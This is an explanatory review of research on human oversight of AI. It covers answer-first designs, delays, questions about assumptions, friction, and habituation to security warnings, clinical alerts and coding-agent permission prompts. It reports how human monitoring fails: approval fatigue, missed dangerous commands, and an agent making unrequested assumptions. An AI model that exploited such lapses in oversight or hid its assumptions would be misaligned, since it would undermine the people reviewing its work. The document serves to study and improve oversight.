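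Answering first didn't slow the radiologists down. They took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 for the others. But they were less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Disagreement could be a useful warning of a mistake, and people who have already made up their minds may not treat it as one.

The dermatologists were nearly as reluctant to revise. Küper and colleagues found that when doctors' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer 14% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, although the AI was right about 79% of the images and the doctors knew roughly how reliable it was.

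The online workers in the meal experiment apparently abandoned correct answers far more often. Without an AI, people got 49% of the relevant meals right, so those who answered first presumably started near that level. If they finished near 27%, the average for the three forcing designs, they must have given up nearly half of their correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion. Answering first only improves decisions if people revise their opinion when the AI is right and keep it when the AI is wrong, and neither the online workers nor the experts were good at this.

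### An AI that gets worse

In most of these experiments, the AI was about equally reliable throughout. In practice, an AI can become less reliable, for example because of a technical fault or because its new cases differ from those it learned from, and the people overseeing it are supposed to notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether answering first helps people notice.

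The participants were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and again afterwards. The other half saw the AI's answer before classifying the recording.

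Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the people who answered first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 reported noticing this.

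Participants who answered first lost accuracy because they replaced right answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they hadn't become worse at the task.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in their own first answers had fallen reliably by the third block, but trust in the AI had not fallen reliably until the fourth. If an AI that people believe is 96% accurate keeps disagreeing with them, they may well conclude that they are the ones making mistakes.

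*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides some independent support for this. It looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. People with the least confidence in their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while the most confident switched 36% of the time. If disagreement with an AI lowers people's confidence, and low confidence makes them give in, then each mistake by a failing AI could make people more likely to accept the next one. But this analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. It also didn't test whether disagreement lowers confidence.

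Self-doubt could also explain why answering first might do harm. People who answer first notice every disagreement with the AI, whereas people who see its answer at the start may never realise that they would have chosen differently. However, the harm is uncertain. The groups differed by 12.5 percentage points in the last block, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The two groups' scores did change differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but it is safer to conclude that answering first did not help than that it made things worse.

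Participants could see a picture of each sound as well as hear it, and in the last block the researchers took the picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from the effect of the AI's mistakes. An AI that is wrong every time is also an extreme case. Because the AI always got worse in the same order, tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Participants had only the recording and a few details about the patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient, though probably with less time and more distractions.

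Even if answering first doesn't improve people's decisions, the first answers could help an organisation notice that its AI is failing. Suppose a doctor judges 75% of heart sounds correctly unaided and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The doctor's first answers will match the AI's 70% of the time when the AI is 90% accurate, 50% of the time when it is 50% accurate, and 25% of the time when it is always wrong. A hospital that tracked this rate across many doctors could see the drop quickly, even if no individual doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems themselves, because they can spot a malfunction more easily than a doctor who sees one patient at a time. They also note that having to answer first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

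### How a delay affects people's opinion of the AI

A forced delay gives people time to think about the AI's answer, but it may also change what they think of the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 Americans to use a chatbot for writing and advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend who was considering a career change. The chatbot used the same model for everyone but waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it started to reply.

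People who waited longer rated the replies as more thoughtful. The average rating was 5.76 out of 7 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Ratings of usefulness were also higher with a 9-second wait than with a 2-second one (6.44 and 6.19). These differences are small, but they came from the wait alone.

The researchers asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it had affected them. Nearly a third (43) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request. Park's interviews were much more encouraging, as people often said they had used the wait to think. The tasks may explain the difference. Park's participants had to make a judgement of their own and could work on it while they waited, but someone who has just asked a chatbot for a slogan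 has little to do until it arrives.

A designer who adds a delay to make people more critical could therefore end up making the AI look better. During the wait in the meal experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, which could encourage this impression, although the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. Tan and colleagues discuss the ethics of such delays and cite a classification of deceptive designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which an interface imitates mental effort and leads people to think the system has done more reasoning than it has.

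However, the experiment doesn't show that delays increase overreliance. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether people could tell good replies from bad ones, and the delay had no reliable effect on how much people said they trusted the chatbot's information. With a 20-second wait, complaints about frustration and worries that the system wasn't working also became more common.

An earlier study, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when it took a long time to make them. Efendić and colleagues' explanation is that people expect prediction to be hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they see effort as a good sign in a human forecaster but give a slow algorithm no credit for it. Chatbot users may have come to expect the AI to take longer on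 difficult requests. If so, the effect of a delay on trust will depend on how hard people think the task is for the AI, and it may change as they get used to new systems.

Telling people that the pause is for them and not for the AI might avoid the problem, though none of these experiments tested that. Tan and colleagues suggest giving people something to do while they wait, such as answering a short question about what they expect the reply to include.

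## Asking specific questions about the AI's plan or draft

A question about the AI's output gives people something to do during a pause and can help them decide where to look. This matters more as the output gets longer. In the meal experiment, people could compare their own choice of ingredient with the AI's at a glance. A report or plan may run to hundreds of words, and there is usually no single right version to compare it with. Writing the whole report themselves before seeing the AI's version would defeat the purpose of using an AI.

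Long outputs can also be wrong in ways that are harder to see. They may leave something out, or do exactly what the person asked and still not suit them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by itself, for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website, and it matches. But the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, so the class has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The teacher might have caught this by asking what the agent had assumed about the children, but not by checking the price again more slowly.

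People often miss errors in AI outputs, even when reviewing one short recommendation at a time. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed three AI recommendations about everyday decisions. One broke a stated requirement, and another had a factual error that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error.

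A reviewer who is only told to pause still has to decide which part of the text to reread. A specific question narrows the search, but it helps only if it directs the reviewer towards an error. The designer doesn't know in advance where the errors are, so they can at best ask about places where errors are likely, such as the assumptions behind a plan.

### Questions about a plan's assumptions

Many AI tools now write a plan before a draft, and some ask the user to approve the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan help people judge the AI's work. They gave 214 people in the UK and US five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. In each task, participants saw an AI's plan and a draft based on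 it.

The researchers planted one error in three of the five plans, and the drafts carried the error through. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, then saw one of four screens, depending on their group:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** They chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking a suggested answer or by writing their own.
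- **What-if (50 people).** They picked the most critical step and considered how the outcome would change if that step failed or were different.
- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No prompt (60 people).** They clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a judgement as accurate if the feedback identified the planted error or treated error-free work as sound.

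| Measure | Order of the groups | Differences that survived correction for multiple comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Assumptions highest, then both, no prompt, what-if | Assumptions higher than what-if |
| Overreliance | Assumptions lowest, what-if highest | Assumptions lower than what-if |
| Underreliance | Assumptions lowest, then both, what-if, no prompt | None |
| Overall workload | Similar in all groups | None |
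| Mental effort of the prompt | Assumptions lowest, the other two similar | Assumptions lower than both |
| Rated helpfulness of the prompt | Both highest | Both higher than either question alone |

The only reliable difference in accuracy and overreliance was between the assumptions question and the what-if question. None of the prompts reliably did better than no prompt. The reported statistics imply that overreliance was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points lower with the assumptions question than with the what-if question, and accuracy 10 to 13 points higher. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the what-if group was the least accurate of the four, so some of the gap may come from the what-if question making people's judgement worse.

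Even so, the experiment shows that it mattered what the question was about, which the studies of pauses couldn't show. Both groups had to stop and think about the plan, but they got different results. The two questions also differed in how much information they gave. A language model had written suggested assumptions for every step of every plan, which gave the assumptions group some ideas about what might be wrong, whereas the what-if question used the same template each time.

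Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question could help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question prompted this person to return to a step where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that the task didn't include. But a question about each step can't point directly to a step missing from the plan. The experiment wasn't designed to compare types of error, so it can't show whether people overlooked missing steps more often than other errors.

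The group asked the assumptions question had the lowest overreliance and the lowest underreliance, so there was no sign of the usual trade-off between the two. The evidence on underreliance is limited, though, because only two tasks had no planted errors, and one of those was a warm-up with a 45-word draft.

In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues report a second analysis that accounts for differences between people and for each person making five judgements. It appears to contradict the first, putting accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if question. Most likely, this analysis counted inaccurate judgements instead of accurate ones. Reversing the figures would restore the original order. The mistake would also explain why people in this analysis seem to do better on the tasks with planted errors, when the main analysis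 found that they did worse. Even with the figures reversed, it is unclear whether the assumptions question is better than no prompt, because those groups differ clearly in one test in the appendix (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33).

### What users found helpful

Ghosh and colleagues also report a mismatch between what worked and what people liked. Participants found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, though that difference could be due to chance. The mismatch is clearer for the two questions combined. People rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen it. But it took more mental effort than the assumptions question and had no measurable advantage in accuracy or overreliance.

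The interviews don't give a reason to prefer the what-if question either. The 12 people interviewed had tried each question separately, as well as no prompt. Six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. Some found the what-if question deeper but tiring, and one said that it "interrupted my thought process". A cognitive forcing function is supposed to interrupt people, but presumably not when they are already thinking.

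Changes of mind are also a poor guide to whether a prompt works, because a revised rating can be worse than the original. People who answered the assumptions question were more likely to revise their rating of the work than people who got no prompt, but this difference was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for individual differences.

### Effort and information

If reflection prompts work mainly by making people put in effort, then making people work harder for an explanation should improve their decisions. Partial explanations rely on this idea by withholding part of the AI's reasoning so that users have to reconstruct it. Ghosh and colleagues cite work on them by Sander de Jong and colleagues, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), and report that such designs have reduced overreliance.

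But lower overreliance doesn't show that the effort helped. A partial explanation demands more thought, but it also gives people less of the AI's reasoning to be persuaded by. That alone might reduce overreliance, since Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation along with its verdict and confidence.

Another experiment shows that people can use the extra effort in very different ways. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people each write eight answers to essay questions, in 50 to 80 words per answer. Participants wrote one answer alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with each of six deliberately awkward chatbots. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. At the end, they tried to recall what they had written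 and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

| Friction | Gain in ownership over the ordinary chatbot | Reliably better recall? | Reliably better recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Requests need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the request | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Replies are one sentence long | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
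| Replies are visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | No | No |
| Replies are visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

All six frictions increased workload, time and the sense of ownership. People took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. With every friction, they took longer on average than when writing without AI, at least for these very short texts.

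The effects on memory were less consistent across the chatbots. On a recall scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.38 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 for text they wrote alone. Recognition, which required people to tell their own sentence from a close paraphrase, improved reliably only with the question-only chatbot and the one that replied in single sentences. Chen and Gero point out that neither supplied text that people could simply adopt, so people had to put the answer together themselves. The friction most like an answer-first procedure was the only one that didn't reliably improve recall, perhaps because the chatbot then provided finished prose.

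Some of the extra effort went into dealing with the interface. One participant described being preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when replies disappeared. Another met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and a third pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. One participant who used the questioning chatbot already knew what to argue, wanted supporting information, and found more questions frustrating.

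Chen and Gero did not measure whether the answers were correct, so their study can't show whether any friction helps people catch an AI's mistakes. People can remember a paragraph perfectly and feel that it is theirs without noticing an error in it. That feeling might even make them defend the paragraph, as Tetlock's participants did with opinions they had already stated. But such a study can reveal the drawbacks of friction, the ways people get around it, and when people are barely engaged. The low recall with the ordinary chatbot is a warning sign, because someone who can recall little of a 60-word answer half an hour later may not have read it carefully.

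### Showing the choices an agent made

A designer can also take over part of the search by showing people the choices that the AI made without asking them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two research questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Analysts can defensibly answer such a question in many ways, depending for example on which other factors they account for. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive.

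For one question, participants saw a single AI-generated analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either three or all nine analyses, arranged to show which choices led to which results. They stated their beliefs before and after, and the researchers calculated how much weight they had given to the extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

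Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and moves to 15 has given that result a weight of 0.5. Seeing alternatives lowered the average weight by 0.28, and people ended up closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the material and reported more mental load. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further benefit.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a high weight overreliance, but the term means something different here, because none of the analyses was wrong. The design also favoured showing alternatives, because people who saw several analyses always saw the middle one, while people who saw one analysis never did. The experiment shows that a single sound analysis can mislead people and that seeing others limits this, but not that people become better at telling good analyses from bad ones. The stated uncertainty of people who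 saw several analyses hardly increased, although they had just seen defensible analyses lead to opposite conclusions.

The most relevant result for reflection prompts may be that only six of the 48 named a specific alternative by themselves, such as another factor to account for, when the researchers asked what they would try next. One person wanted to try different approaches but added, "I'm not sure what exactly those would entail." A pause would have given this person more time to think of alternatives, whereas the display supplied them.

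Designers can also show an agent's choices while it is still working, when people are waiting anyway. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side panel called Sidecar that does this, described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. In one example, a user asks an agent to build a web tool for organising a shared meal, and the agent picks a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring. The panel lists the formula as a decision worth reviewing. It also suggests ideas the user hasn't mentioned, such as keeping track of allergies.

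Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web tools with and without the panel. The waits typically lasted a little over a minute. People spent 13% of that time in other browser tabs with the panel, compared with 35% without it. With the panel, they felt more involved in what the AI was doing (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5) and felt they considered more alternatives that they wouldn't have thought of themselves (6, compared with 4). Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

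Six participants said they discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, so they could step in. This is encouraging, but Pu and colleagues didn't count how many unwanted decisions people missed, or measure whether the finished work was better. The tasks were also open-ended, the sessions were short, and five people said novelty contributed to their interest.

Participants' comments suggest that the choice of what to show matters a lot. A designer with no coding background wanted to know where the agent had got the font and spacing, but she was shown gaps in an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. Another participant felt comfortable thinking one step ahead but kept getting new suggestions while still following up the last one.

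### When the AI asks about the user's preferences

An assistant could avoid some unwanted choices by asking the user before it starts. The teacher's agent, for example, could have asked where the children lived. Zheng and colleagues found that such clarifying questions made people less careful, even though the questions interrupt the user and require some thought.

In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement. Half of the participants got the AI's recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. For everyone, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

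One decision was about buying a smart lock and having it working within a week. The AI might ask whether the person would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to install it themselves, a faulty recommendation would fit that choice but suggest a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
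| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Identified the broken requirement in writing | 38% | 30% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the last could be due to chance. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and felt less need to double-check its recommendations. Their general trust in it was not reliably higher.

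People were most likely to miss errors in the parts that the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged when the error was in one of those parts, and 23% identified the error in writing. When the error was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, 43% accepted the recommendation unchanged and 37% identified the error in writing. Someone who has just discussed how to install the lock may feel that installation is settled and not check the delivery date.

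Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of this effect comes from the questions and how much from the tailored recommendations. A paragraph may look right to readers just because it reflects a choice they have just made. Real assistants use questions and tailored recommendations together, though, so their users would experience the combined effect.

Clarifying questions had the opposite trade-off to cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, which helped only when the AI was wrong. They raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13 points. If every mistake counts equally, clarifying questions reduce mistakes overall unless the AI is wrong more than about half the time. But this probably overstates how much they improve judgement. People sometimes asked for changes to correct recommendations because they preferred another option, and they did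 so less often when the assistant had already asked about their preferences. Some of the gain therefore came from better recommendations, while the loss came from people accepting more faulty ones.

Clarifying questions and the assumptions question may have had such different results because the former direct users' attention to their own preferences, while the latter directs it to the AI's work. A recommendation can respect a user's preferences and still break a requirement. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a question after the recommendation that asks users to compare it with their requirements, and having the system more thoroughly check the parts it asked about. They didn't test either idea, but they cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

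## How repeated prompts lose their effect

Most experiments on reflection prompts last less than an hour, and participants see each prompt only a few times. In the experiment on AI-written plans, people answered the question about assumptions five times. Someone who oversees an AI at work may see the same prompt dozens of times a day for months, and may have stopped reading it by the second week. The best evidence on how people respond to this much repetition comes from computer security and hospitals, where people have clicked through warnings for decades.

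### How approving becomes automatic

When people see a prompt repeatedly, they pay less attention to it, an effect called habituation. As Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it. When another warning appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. Attention partly recovers after a break, because the model fades like other memories. It also recovers when a warning looks new.

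People who stop reading prompts click "approve" rather than "reject" because approving lets them carry on with their work. Suppose a coding agent, an AI that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, needs the user's approval for each command. The user reads the first few, and they are all harmless. Rejecting a command holds up the work, while approving it brings the small, immediate reward of letting the work continue. Reading the command takes time and almost never changes the answer. Before long, the user recognises the approval box by its shape and clicks "approve" without reading, so when a dangerous command eventually appears, the user approves that too.

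Some of this loss of attention is reasonable. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and it takes 30 seconds to read a command properly, the user has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the command would do. A reflection prompt makes each check take longer, which gives people more reason to look for a shortcut.

Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. In an online experiment, people who had got used to a frequent, ordinary notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. People may therefore ignore a new reflection prompt sooner if it looks like other pop-ups.

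### Security warnings

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialog boxes designed to make people look at the most important line. In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing computer games reached a website that seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in. The dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or a misspelled imitation. In the second, a game asked 573 people for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer.

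One of the designs highlighted the critical line and disabled the approve button for five seconds. The second experiment also included a ten-second version. The table shows how many people approved each request:

| | Suspicious request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, plain dialog | 61% | 63% |
| Plug-in, highlight and 5-second delay | 31% | 60% |
| File access, plain dialog | 51% | 57% |
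| File access, highlight and 5-second delay | 27% | 36% |
| File access, highlight and 10-second delay | 19% | 24% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the imitation almost as often as the genuine version. The highlight and delay halved bad installations and barely affected good ones. In the second experiment, however, people also approved fewer harmless requests, and doubling the delay reduced good approvals about as much as bad ones. The groups with a delay had fewer than 40 people each, and the design's advantage over the plain dialog was not statistically significant.

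Everyone in these two experiments saw the dialog only once. In a third experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing the same dialog as many times as they could. For the first half of the time, one line in the dialog showed how many times they had dismissed it. That line then changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early.

Only 14% of people with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. A high-contrast design, with yellow text on black, did no better (15%), although it had worked fairly well on people who saw it only once. With the highlight and delay, 59% followed the instruction immediately, and nearly three quarters did so when they had to retype the line before they could continue. The researchers knew which line would change and could direct people straight to it, which may not be possible with a reflection prompt. People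 who found these designs annoying may also have been more motivated to look for a way out of them.

In this experiment, everyone had seen the dialog many times before the line changed, so there was no way to tell how much their attention had faded. A 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups who had seen the dialog only a few times. Among people who saw the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change by about two thirds. Some of the attention-grabbing designs also lost some of their effect, but the two that made people interact with the changing text kept theirs.

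Vance and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary work than five minutes of rapid clicking. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to refuse any app with one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

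At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. The students still rated the risky permissions as very concerning at the end (6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones), so they hadn't forgotten the risk.

Inattention may not explain the whole decline. The apps were actually harmless, so students who ignored a warning saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. The main outcome also covered only apps with risky permissions, so it doesn't measure whether the changing warnings led students to reject more apps without risky permissions.

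In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention as they looked at 260 warnings a day for five days. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days. A reviewer who sees prompts every day may therefore pay less attention to them on Friday than on Monday, even after a night's break.

### Clinical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that, in earlier research, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors who get too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to the important ones.

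A high override rate doesn't establish this, though. If 90 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who judges every one correctly will override 90% of them. The same review notes that many drug alerts are clinically irrelevant. An override rate, like the rate at which people disagree with an AI, is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts were right.

Researchers have mostly not measured how repeated prompts lose their effect. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate.

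Ray and colleagues use an earlier study to show why it matters what leads doctors to override alerts. Overrides of drug interaction alerts were the most likely to be wrong, but these were not the alerts doctors overrode most often. If doctors had simply been tired of alerts, they would probably have overridden all kinds at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case explaining the severity clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts.

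Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a large, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would suit reflection prompts well. To use it, an organisation would need to record how reviewers handle both good and bad AI outputs when a prompt is new, then check again months later.

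If doctors ignore alerts, a hospital can make them harder to bypass. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop", an alert that almost completely blocked an order. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the existing intervention by a pharmacist. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. Doctors didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

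The review board stopped the trial after about six months because treatment was delayed for four patients who needed a drug immediately, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The trial's main measure couldn't detect this problem because it counted a success whenever a doctor gave up on the drug, even if the patient needed it. This is a serious form of underreliance, in which the prompt stops good decisions as well as bad ones.

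The trial is also weak evidence about habituation, because the blocking alert appeared only 194 times in total and few doctors can have seen it often enough to get used to it. Unlike a warning, a block still prevents the action when the doctor has stopped reading the alerts. But someone has to be able to lift it quickly when the order is right, and people may come to lift it automatically too.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

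The data closest to AI oversight come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The tool normally showed users a permission prompt before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue" and reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

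Approving 97% of commands isn't necessarily careless, for the same reason that overriding 90% of alerts isn't. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe and routine, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. Users' settings partly support this. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

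A controlled study gives more direct evidence because the right answer was known. A research company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

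Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Similarly, in research on security warnings, more repetition cut the share of people who noticed a change by about two thirds.

However, habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen relatively few prompts. Perhaps they had learned to click through such prompts in their earlier work, or didn't understand the commands. They were also working in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command couldn't harm a project they cared about. By contrast, the students in the app experiment, who had passed a quiz on what to refuse, started by rejecting 87% of the risky apps.

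The decline may also reflect differences in which testers reached the later prompts. If sessions lasted about the same time for everyone, people who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often than people who read each command. The late group would then include more testers who were careless from the start, even if nobody's attention faded. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. It also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so the study measures their response to bad actions (r) but not to good ones (a).

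Anthropic also had a reason to present human review as weak, because it published the figures to justify replacing most of the permission prompts with an automated check by default. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In the earlier post, it conceded that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Results from paid testers in a study also don't show how well a careful engineer would do on a system they are responsible for.

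### Whether a reflection prompt would fade more slowly

Anthropic's prompts only offered a choice between approving and rejecting. No group in the study had to wait, give a reason or answer a question, so the study can't show whether a reflection prompt would have helped people catch more of the dangerous commands or stayed effective for longer.

The best reason for optimism is that *Harder to Ignore?* found repetition didn't weaken the designs that made people interact with the text, probably because people had to look at the relevant line to complete a task such as retyping it. But the instruction in that experiment was easy to follow once people had noticed it, whereas someone can retype a dangerous command perfectly without realising what it does.

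Many reflection prompts don't require people to look at the output. They can read their email during a forced delay, or type "looks fine" in a box meant for their reasons. Participants in the experiment on awkward chatbots found similar ways around the 20-word minimum. People also learn to perform a required action quickly. One of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' designs made people drag the mouse across the critical line, which took them a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five after practice. Most of that improvement was harmless, because they first had to learn what to do, but it shows how little time a familiar prompt may take.

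A question should keep its effect longer if its answer depends on the output being reviewed. People can learn to answer "Are you sure?" without thinking, because the answer is almost always the same. A question such as "Which folder will this command delete?" has a new answer each time, which the software could check. This is a plausible inference from the experiments on dialogs, but it needs to be tested over several weeks.

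The effect faded in only one of the two longest studies of prompts that involved some reflection. Twitter users became more likely to send an offensive reply unchanged as they saw more prompts. But in the antibiotics trial, doctors who had to type a reason were still prescribing far fewer unnecessary antibiotics after 18 months. These doctors knew that colleagues might read their reasons, a concern Twitter users didn't have. The antibiotics prompt also appeared only when a doctor was about to prescribe against the guidelines, so the better it worked, the less often doctors saw it. A prompt attached to every AI output would appear just as often however well it worked.

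### Fewer, varied or earlier prompts

Showing fewer prompts is the remedy with the clearest support. *Harder to Ignore?* found that people who had seen a plain dialog fewer times were more likely to notice a change in it. Attention to warnings also partly recovers after a break. If harmless prompts were removed, a larger share of the remaining ones would deserve attention. But someone has to decide which prompts to remove, and Ray and colleagues warn that more selective drug alerts could lead to dangerous omissions.

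Even if fewer prompts had kept Anthropic's testers as attentive as they were early in a session, the testers would still have missed about five out of six dangerous commands. They would also have needed other help, such as a clearer explanation of what each command would do.

Newton (2026), a study of junior doctors, recommends improving the design of alerts, changing how hospitals use them, and letting individuals customise them. Customisation is useful because experts need fewer reminders than beginners. But many Claude Code users, given that freedom, turned the prompts off altogether, so an employer would probably want to keep some prompts compulsory.

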